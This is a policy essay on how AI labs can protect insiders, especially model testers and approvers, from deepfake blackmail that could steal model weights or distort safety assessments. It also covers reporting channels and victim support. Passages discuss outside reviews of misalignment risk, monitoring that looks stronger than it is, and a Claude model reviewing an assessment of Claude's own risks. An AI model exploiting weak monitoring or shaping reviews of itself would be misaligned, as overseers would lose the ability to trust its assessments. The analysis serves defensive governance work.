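The table shows how much each measure helps when the insider is honest, vetted and frightened.

| Measure | Against theft of weights | Against disclosure of know-how |
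|---|---|---|
| Vetting and repeated screening | Very little, since the employee has nothing to hide | Very little, for the same reason |
| Training that covers fakes | Useful if she reports the threat before acting | Useful, and one of the few measures that can prevent a conversation |
| Activity monitoring | Good against large copies, weak against small favours | Weak, although good logs can help to disprove a forged leak |
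| Fewer people with access | Strong, because most employees have nothing to hand over | Moderate, because many people need know-how to do their jobs |
| Multi-party authorisation | Strong if one person is coerced and the other really checks; weak if both give in | Useful for access to documents, useless for what she remembers |
| Limits on outgoing data | Strong if they cover every copy of the weights | Almost none, because the most valuable ideas are tiny |
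| Separate offices and compartments | Moderate, mainly by restricting physical access | Moderate, by restricting how much one person knows |
| Protection for threatened staff and their families | Useful, because it reduces the pressure itself | Useful, and especially important because technical limits do so little |

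## How well are safety decisions protected?

A blackmailer could influence a lab's safety decisions with less risk of detection than if they stole its model weights, but with less certainty of success, because several people normally see the evidence before a release. But someone who shapes that evidence early on, or who makes the final decision, can change the outcome without copying a file or entering a restricted area.

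### How a release is approved

Suppose the invented engineer tests models instead of building them, and the "one small thing" the blackmailer wants is a milder sentence about what a new model can do. What happens to that sentence depends on the lab. The table draws on the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, and the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

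| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the model and writes the assessment | In-house experts, who draft a Risk Report | Staff, who write one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards | Staff, who write a safety case, meaning an argument that the model is safe enough |
| Advises | Other employees and usually some trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group | Little published detail |
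| Approves | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone they designate | An internal governance body |
| Can object or overrule | Any employee can report a breach of the policy; the board must approve in some cases | Any employee can raise concerns; the board can reverse a decision | Little published detail |

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, normally learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already create.

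OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group, whose members serve one-year terms. The chair makes any final decisions for the group, but the leadership can act without it, and the group has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI (2025) said in an update on its voluntary commitments that a board committee could delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved.

In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The *Financial Times* had reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. That team assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI says it still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In September, the company still used the existing framework to rate Astra, the first model it placed in the highest category for hacking ability (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives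 the reasons).

### Where one judgement counts most

One person has the most influence at the start and end of this process. At the start, the tester decides how hard to push the model, whether a strange result is a fault in the test, and which examples to include in the write-up. Most later readers see the write-up rather than the raw results. At the end, one or two executives decide. In between, many people comment, so a single frightened commenter can't achieve much.

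Anthropic has also moved from fixed rules towards judgement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy defined levels of capability and the protections each one required, and that the company promised to pause if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. The current version calls for a strong argument that a model is safe, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This gives a coerced assessor more room to reach the conclusion a blackmailer wants, though the change may well be sensible, since models keep becoming too capable for the existing tests.

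In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that ruling out one of its thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The first edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, rated one risk as "very low", two as "very low but not negligible", and a fourth as low with substantial uncertainty. Honest experts could disagree about which rating fits, and an employee who chose one under threat would leave no unusual access record.

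Monitoring works well against a threatened employee who tries to copy the model weights, but it is almost useless against a threatened tester who chooses milder wording. Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose that one tester in 1,000 is acting under threat and will always choose the milder wording, while honest testers choose it 40% of the time. Seeing the milder wording then raises the chance that the tester is under threat from 0.1% to 0.25%. Now suppose that the threatened employee tries to copy the model weights instead, and that only one honest employee in 100,000 would do so. An attempted copy then raises the chance of a threat from 0.1% to 99%.

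Haste is just as ambiguous. A tester who skips a follow-up experiment may be afraid, or may have a launch on Thursday.

### What the checks can catch

Written reasons make a coerced judgement harder to sustain. OpenAI records its advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, also requires staff to document why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable developments could undermine that justification. A coerced author therefore has to give reasons that other readers will accept and that the model's later behaviour won't contradict. If the model does something the assessment ruled out, investigators can start with that assessment, but the model will already be in use.

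Anthropic promises to share its final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. A reader who helped with the experiments might notice that the worst result is missing. This is probably the best existing protection against a coerced tester, but it depends on some of those readers knowing the raw results. Anthropic also aims to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders. Such a search could detect a deleted result more easily than it could detect an overly optimistic sentence.

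Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists in its contents a review by Claude of one risk assessment. A blackmailer could not threaten Claude with a fake video of its private life. But the assessment concerned the risks from Claude models, so Claude was not a disinterested reviewer.

Boards help most when someone has coerced an executive, because few others can overrule a chief executive. They help less when someone has coerced a tester, because directors mostly rely on the same reports as the executives.

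Worried colleagues can use whistleblower channels. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and have a choice of recipients. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. California's SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel to employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. These channels are for reporting dangers or broken rules, so a colleague who only finds a paragraph too mild may have nothing to report. They are also not designed to help a tester who is being threatened.

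SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model, and bans them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it might not apply to a lab whose own tester had misled it.

None of the three labs appears to have published anything about what happens when someone threatens a person who writes, reviews or approves a safety assessment. OpenAI's governance framework mentions extortion only as a crime that a model might commit, and its measures against insiders are screening, training and monitoring. Anthropic bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, but its policy has no similar rule for reviewers under threat. The nearest measure is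 Anthropic's recommendation that, once models can automate most AI research, all labs should have controls that stop even their chief executives from getting around the rules for using models internally. Such controls would limit what a coerced executive could do with a model, but wouldn't stop the executive from approving a dangerous release.

### What an outside reviewer could see

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Its October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the danger that models might act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the August report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did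 neither, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions before publication.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

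A reviewer like this can catch a conclusion that goes further than the evidence without knowing whether the author was frightened, careless or optimistic. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. But if a coerced tester had left a result out of the internal August report, Jurkovic and colleagues could not have found it.

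Better access makes such an omission easier to find. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The October review came out five days later but was done under the old terms. In November, METR published two documents based on much more non-public information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

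The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR saw far more in November than it had in October, when it saw fairly little but could publish its whole review. Because of the redactions, readers had to take much of the November assessment on trust. A blackmailer could gain more by threatening an evaluator when readers rely more on that evaluator's word.

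No one is known to have tried that, but METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and probed its infrastructure in May. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. This is a fair objection to treating METR as a regulator. But a coerced tester is a narrower problem, and a reviewer without formal power can still find a missing result and say so publicly.

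Using several evaluators would help more, because a blackmailer would have to influence all of them. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. But its policy lets it divide a Risk Report among reviewers by expertise, and reviewers who read different sections can't check one another.

### Threats meant to stop a release

Besides competitors, someone who believes a model is dangerous might feel justified in using threats to delay its release. The target may also feel less guilty about giving in to a demand for more caution than to a demand to hide a danger.

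Rules that make it harder for a blackmailer to force a release can also make it easier to block one. The table uses the same invented 5% chance that a threatened person gives in as the earlier example about copying weights. It assumes that the blackmailer threatens every approver and that all of them would otherwise decide against what the blackmailer wants.

| Rule | Chance of forcing a release | Chance of blocking a release |
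|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 5% | 5% |
| Two people must both approve | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two out of three must approve | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Anthropic's process resembles the second row if both executives have to agree, although a chief executive and a subordinate aren't really independent. OpenAI's resembles the first row. Its advisers can't block releases, so a blackmailer who wants to prevent a release has little reason to threaten them, but that also means they can't stop a chief executive who has given in to a threat.

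A lab that is forced to delay a release loses money and perhaps its lead, but a forced delay is easier to reverse than a forced release. That is a good reason to accept the weakness in the second row, though a weaker one when the release would make people safer, for example by fixing a flaw in a model already in use.

### Smears

Someone can influence a decision without making a demand. A forged message in which a tester seems to mock the public, or to take money from a rival, could discredit her findings just before the lab decides. Even a fake that nobody at the lab believes could have much the same effect as coercion if it made her colleagues reluctant to be seen relying on her work. Anthropic's ban on reviewers with close personal ties to its staff is reasonable, but it means forged evidence of a romance with an employee could disqualify an outside reviewer.

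Sustained hostility can drive officials from their jobs even without fabricated material, as it did with some public health officials in the United States. Researchers who surveyed local health departments and followed media reports found about 1,500 instances of harassment between March 2020 and January 2021. Over the same period, 222 officials left their posts, more than a third of them in places with reported harassment. Harassment doesn't explain all of these departures, since exhaustion and politics also drove people out.

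A smear does less damage when the evidence doesn't depend on one person's reputation. If another tester can repeat the experiment from the records and get the same result, it hardly matters what anyone believes about the first tester.

### How other fields protect judgement

Since 1967, juries in England and Wales have been able to reach a verdict by ten votes to two, partly because a criminal could otherwise prevent a conviction by bribing or frightening a single juror. A criminal now has to sway three jurors, by the same arithmetic as in the table, though it is hard to tell how many attempts the rule has prevented.

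When that isn't enough, English courts can hold a trial without a jury. A trial over a 2004 robbery at Heathrow airport collapsed in 2008 after what the judge considered a serious attempt at jury tampering. The Court of Appeal doubted that police protection would be enough for a new jury, partly because someone might reach the jurors through their families. A judge sitting alone convicted four men in 2010. Removing the jury allowed the trial to finish, but the judge then needed protection in place of the twelve jurors.

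Peru and Colombia hid the identities of judges in terrorism and drug cases in the 1990s. This made the judges harder to find, but it also made it nearly impossible for defendants to challenge a biased one, and international human rights bodies condemned the practice. Labs face a milder version of this tradeoff, because leaving testers' names out of published reports makes the testers harder to target but also harder to hold to account.

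The evidence that job security matters is better for judges. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon found in 2004 that elected trial judges in Pennsylvania gave longer sentences as their next election approached. Federal judges don't face that pressure because they are appointed for life. By this standard, OpenAI's safety advisers are badly protected, because they serve for a year at a time and the executives they advise decide whether to reappoint them. A tester who is sure of keeping her job has less to fear from the release of a fake video, although life tenure wouldn't stop a blackmailer from threatening her with one.

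In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in the two months before a deadline were later more likely to have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, conscientious reviewers make worse decisions under time pressure even when nobody threatens them, so a rushed and mistaken approval is weak evidence of coercion.

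The FDA is more useful as a model for handling disagreement. In 2016, a senior official approved eteplirsen, a drug for a rare muscle disease, against the advice of the agency's own reviewers. One of them appealed to the commissioner, who let the approval stand. The agency published the memos from both sides, so anyone could see who had overruled whom and why. There is no good evidence on whether publishing the memos would protect reviewers from threats, but a coerced official would have had to defend the decision in public against named colleagues. Anthropic passes internal criticism of its Risk Reports to its board and the Trust, but has not committed to publishing it.

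## What should a lab do about blackmail threats?

A lab should make it safer for a threatened employee to report than to comply. It has to do most of that work before anyone receives a threat, because whether an employee reports one depends on what they already know about how the lab treats people who ask for help.

Some employees will face blackmail even if no spy targets the lab. About one adult in seven has faced a threat to share their intimate images, according to RMIT's *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate*. NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute, surveyed 4,862 people and found that 3.6% had experienced sextortion, meaning threats to share such images unless the victim does something. At these rates, between 36 and about 140 employees at a 1,000-person lab have had such an experience at some point. Most cases will have nothing to do with AI,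 but how the lab handles them will show other employees what to expect.

### Before anyone receives a threat

The lab should promise that reporting a threat won't by itself cost anyone their pay, job or visa sponsorship. Sponsorship matters because a foreign engineer in the United States on an H-1B, the usual permit for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing her job. The words "by itself" limit the promise to the act of reporting, so it doesn't cover everything the report might reveal.

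The best evidence for such promises comes from aviation. In 2001, Denmark began to require air traffic controllers to report their mistakes, and in return it protected them from punishment and kept their names confidential. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The promise doesn't explain the whole increase, because the law also made reporting compulsory. It may also work less well for blackmail, since a controller who lets two planes get too close has less to be embarrassed about than an employee threatened with the release of a sex video.

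It also matters who receives the report. In the 1970s, American pilots were reluctant to describe their errors to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected the reports and removed the names. A lab should likewise name a contact outside both the employee's line of management and the team that investigates leaks. The contact could be a trained staff member or an outside lawyer.

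Even a good contact won't be the first person many victims tell. *Sextortion*, a review of 24 studies, reports that 13% to 18% of victims went to the police. In one of the surveys, about half confided in a relative or friend and a third told nobody. In another, 81% of those who kept silent felt embarrassed or ashamed, and 68% worried about the consequences of telling someone. According to NSCR, victims commonly talk to someone close to them before they approach a professional.

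Liggett O'Malley, Grosholz and Ozuni (2026), in *What Predicts Law Enforcement Reporting Among Male Sextortion Victims?*, surveyed 222 men and found that those who had told a trusted person were more likely to have gone to the police. Men who felt guilt or shame were also more likely to report, while men with a depressed mood were less likely. These are correlations, so persuading someone to tell a friend might not lead to a report. But a lab loses nothing by letting a colleague or spouse make the first call, and it should teach all staff how to respond when a colleague confides in them. In one study in the review, victims found it helpful when people listened without judging them, but felt lonelier when judged.

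Whoever takes blackmail reports can't promise employees complete secrecy, because the lab has to know if someone is trying to get its models. But they can promise to pass on only the threat, the demand and the sender's details, and to keep any images from the employee's manager. Employees should know this before they call.

Training should include an example with a fabricated video and one with a forged leak, so that staff know the promise covers both. MITRE's experiment showed that many people fail to report even approaches that wouldn't embarrass them, so exercises are useful. But a lab should never test people with fake sexual images of themselves, or with anything else that would frighten them. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy tested its staff with an email offering a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people fell for it, and the company had to apologise for the cruelty of the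 test. A similar test using blackmail could destroy staff's trust in the lab, which is what the test would be meant to measure.

Families also need the contact's number, because the blackmailer may approach them first. The FBI has warned of criminals who send relatives fake videos as proof that they are holding someone hostage, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *FBI Warns of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Fueling Kidnapping, Extortion Scams* (2025). The FBI's advice includes agreeing on a family code word and trying to reach the person before paying, as TechRadar's *FBI warns of kidnapping scams as hackers turn to AI* reports. A lab can do less for relatives who live under a hostile government, but it can pay for a lawyer or move the employee to a role in which they could no longer meet the blackmailer's demand.

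A lab's promise not to punish a contractor doesn't bind the firm that employs them, so the lab needs to put the same protection into its contract with that firm.

### The first day

Suppose the engineer rings the contact early on Monday. The contact should first ask whether she is safe, including whether she has thought of harming herself. Thorn's *The state of sextortion in 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and one in seven of the sextortion victims among them had harmed themselves because of the experience. Adults may cope better, but an employer shouldn't assume so.

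The contact should then ask her to keep everything, including the original file, the sender's address and the times, because frightened people often delete such messages. One trained person should store a copy that colleagues can't open. Staff may worry that sharing the video is itself a crime. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which punishes publishing intimate images without consent, exempts good-faith disclosures to the police and disclosures reasonably intended to help the person shown.

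The engineer should neither pay nor do the favour the sender asks for. The review cites a Canadian study of posts on a Reddit forum for victims, in which blackmailers asked for more money in 93% of cases where the victim had paid. People whose trouble ended after one payment had less reason to post there, so the true share may be lower. The FBI has long advised sextortion victims to ignore and block the sender. This is good advice against a criminal gang, but if a foreign intelligence service might be behind the message, she should ask investigators before blocking the sender, because they may learn something from the next message.

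The contact shouldn't tell her that blackmailers never carry out their threats. They did in about half of the incidents in one survey in the review, and in 40% of those in a smaller interview study. Those studies included many former partners with a personal grudge, so the rates may not apply to a stranger. But if the contact reassures her and the video appears on Wednesday, she will have little reason to believe anything else the lab tells her.

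If the demand concerns the lab's work, the lab should report it to the police or a counterintelligence agency even if the targeted employee would prefer not to, and it should tell staff about this policy in advance. If the blackmailer wants only money, the employee should decide whether to report it. In the United States, the FBI handles both kinds of case. According to an FBI alert, scammers use AI-generated videos to pose as FBI staff and prey on people who have already been victims, so the lab should already know an agent there by name.

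The main reason to report a blackmail threat is that investigators may recognise the sender from other cases. An arrest is unlikely. UK Safer Internet Centre's *Sextortion Report* found that only one perpetrator had gone to prison in 127 cases, and that victims were dissatisfied with the police. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that American military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives call this help one-sided.

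If a lab offers no help, its employee is left to search for it online. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, announced that a court had temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation, which sold help to sextortion victims (FTC, 2026). The agency alleges that the company took at least $60 million from February 2023 to July 2026. According to the complaint, as reported by Smalley (2026) in *FTC*, customers paid between $1,499 and $20,000 for a first round of services, and staff invented chat transcripts, reused saved map coordinates to show that they had located the blackmailer, and said the police wouldn't help. It also alleges that staff warned customers in the military that they could face a dishonourable discharge.

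The case is undecided, but the FBI's *For-Profit Companies Charging Sextortion Victims for Assistance and Using Deceptive Tactics* describes similar conduct and recommends the police and non-profit organisations instead. A lab can choose a lawyer, a forensic examiner and a counsellor in advance and pay them itself.

The hardest choice is what to do about the threatened employee's access. If she keeps all of it, she can still copy files or approve someone else's request out of fear, but suspending her would inflict part of the harm the blackmailer threatened. A better course is to remove only her most dangerous permissions, such as copying model weights or approving changes to the code that guards them, for perhaps five working days. She keeps her pay, title and other work.

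This should happen automatically whenever anyone reports a threat, so that it implies nothing about the person. Many American police forces similarly put every officer who has shot someone on paid leave, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. If the engineer tests models, a colleague should repeat her recent tests, but she should remain part of the discussion. Otherwise anyone could remove an inconvenient tester before a release by sending her fabricated material.

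An employee may already have done what the blackmailer asked before she reports the threat. The lab's promise of leniency can't cover every breach, but the lab can say in advance that a quick confession will count strongly in her favour. It could adapt a rule from American aviation, where a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A lab would want a shorter deadline, since on the first day it may still be able to stop a stolen file from leaving the building.

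### The following weeks

An outside examiner should investigate how the message arrived, whether anyone has broken into the targeted employee's devices, and what the lab's own records show. The examiner also has to look at her private phone, which requires her consent. She is more likely to consent if a written agreement limits the search to evidence about the threat and bars the lab from using anything else the examiner finds, except evidence of serious danger. The examiner often won't be able to prove the video is fake. The lab should therefore decide beforehand to restore her full access if nobody substantiates the accusation. Otherwise, a blackmailer could keep her under suspicion indefinitely.

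If the video appears online, she can ask the platform to remove it. American law requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. An authorised person can file the request, so the lab can pay a lawyer to search for the video and file on her behalf. The FTC began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026, and a platform can face a penalty of $53,088 for each violation (FTC, 2026). If the platform has not removed the video after 48 hours, she can report the platform on a government website, as FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.

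The law is poorly suited to her actual threat, which is to send a video to three people. The table shows how the law applies to different kinds of fabricated material about an adult.

| Material | Must a platform remove it? | Does the Act punish the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake nude or sex video on a public platform | Yes, in the agency's view | Yes, with up to 18 months in prison |
| The same video in an email | No, the Act excludes email | Uncertain |
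| Fake video of an affair without nudity or sex | No | No |
| Cloned voice, forged messages or planted files | No | No |

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains the uncertainty in the second row. The Act punishes threats to "publish" a fake but doesn't define the word, so a court might decide that sending a video to one person isn't publishing it. It also notes that the part on removal mentions intimate images but not "digital forgeries", the Act's term for fakes. The agency enforces that part against fakes anyway, but a court could disagree. The criminal provisions also make an exception for matters of public concern, which someone who smeared a lab's chief executive might try to use.

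Other laws fill some of these gaps. Under American federal law, threatening someone's reputation to extort money or anything else of value carries up to two years in prison. In England and Wales, threatening to share an intimate image, real or fake, has carried up to two years since January 2024. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the image exists, so the offence also covers bluffs. None of these laws does much against a sender in a country that won't extradite them.

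The engineer can also act before the video spreads. StopNCII, a free service from a British charity, lets people create a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on their own device. Participating platforms can then block copies without receiving the image from her. The service works for fakes, but only on those platforms, and it may miss edited copies.

If the sender does email the video to the husband, the manager and the journalist, the contact should help her reach her husband first, while the lab speaks to the manager and tells the journalist that the video is part of an extortion attempt. A public statement at this stage would tell thousands of people about a video that three have seen. Once the video is public, people may take the lab's silence as a sign that it doubts her. Singapore's government and the American ambassador in Moscow both spoke up quickly for the people in the fakes.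 With her consent, the lab can say that someone tried to blackmail an employee, that she reported it, and that she keeps her job. It should call the video fake only if it has evidence, because if it is wrong, people won't believe its next denial.

She may need support long after the messages stop. In the British research, 54% of victims didn't know whether anyone had published their material, and that uncertainty can last for years. The lab can pay for counselling for her, and for her husband if he wants it. It can also pay someone to keep checking the internet so that she doesn't have to. When it closes the case, it should give her the outcome in writing and make sure her personnel file doesn't describe her as a security concern.

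### Objections to leniency

A guilty employee could abuse these measures. Suppose an engineer who has been selling secrets learns that investigators are examining his downloads, and falsely reports that a blackmailer has threatened him with forged logs. The promise would protect him from punishment for reporting, but not from the investigation. On the same day, he would lose the permissions he needs to steal more and an examiner would secure the records he wants to discredit, so he would gain some time at most. A knowingly false report should be a disciplinary offence, but the lab mustn't treat a report as false just because it can't confirm it, since that would make reporting risky for honest employees.

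The problem is harder when the material shows a real crime. A lab can't promise immunity from prosecution, which only the authorities can grant, and it might be unable to keep an employee who has committed a serious offence. That employee has a good reason to stay silent, and no internal rule can remove it entirely. But most people who need the lab's promise haven't committed a crime, and a promise with exceptions can still bring in reports. The American aviation reporting system doesn't protect crimes or deliberate violations either, yet pilots and others have sent it around two million reports.

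The lab can also pay for an independent lawyer for the threatened employee. The lab's own lawyers represent the company, and since a 1981 Supreme Court case they have usually warned employees of this before interviewing them. A lawyer who represents only the employee can hear the whole story in confidence and then arrange how to report the threat. The lab would learn that someone is trying to coerce its staff, but perhaps not everything it wants to know.

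### Objections to monitoring

Staff may stop confiding in a lab that watches them closely. Chase Thiel and colleagues tested a related effect in an experiment with about 200 American employees. Those who believed they were under surveillance cheated more often on a task, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly. In 2022, Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of workers and found that monitoring slightly increased stress and did not improve performance on average. Workers responded better when monitoring was less intrusive and employers were open about it.

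Neither study measured whether people report blackmail, but both suggest that the objection is serious. Martin and Mercer add that high trust benefits organisations in many ways besides reducing insider risk. A lab still can't give up monitoring, since an alarm on large copies of model weights protects against every kind of insider. The lab can monitor files and machines closely without monitoring staff's private lives, and it can tell staff what it records.

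### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Warnings about foreign spies can easily turn into suspicion of colleagues, and staff who feel unsafe are unlikely to report a threat. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative against economic espionage. Several of its cases against academics collapsed, and the department ended the programme in February 2022 after critics accused it of bias. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities around that time, and 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers.

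The lab should act because someone has reported a threat, never because of a person's nationality. It can check whether foreign-born employees wait longer than others to get their access back. Before an employee gives any names, the lab should tell her what it will pass on to the government. It should also offer her an immigration lawyer. The lab can't promise how the FBI will treat her, and this will probably keep some people silent whatever the lab does.

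### What a lab can measure

A lab can track three figures without waiting for a real case.

| Measure | How to collect it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rate in exercises | Send harmless suspicious approaches to staff who have agreed to take part, and count reports within a day | Volunteers are more alert, and the test causes no shame |
| Hours to first help | Make test calls at night and at weekends, and time how long it takes to reach a trained person | An automatic reply isn't help |
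| Share of staff who trust the channel | Have an outside firm ask anonymously whether people would report a fake video, a forged leak and a real secret | People may overestimate their own courage |

Small samples make the first figure unreliable. If 39 of 100 people report a test message, the true rate could plausibly be between 29% and 49%. A lab would need about 320 people in each of two exercises to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 39% to 50%.

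The second figure should be in hours because blackmailers move quickly. In Thorn's survey, 30% of young victims faced demands within a day of first contact. For the third, the gap between answers may be more useful than the average. If 80% of staff would report a fake video but only 30% would report a forged leak, the lab knows that staff don't believe its promise about forged leaks.

The number of real reports is harder to interpret. A rise could mean that staff are receiving more threats or that they trust the lab enough to report more of them. The 60-fold rise in Danish aviation reports, for example, didn't mean that flying had become that much more dangerous. If a lab rewarded its security team for fewer reports, the team would have a reason to discourage staff from reporting threats.
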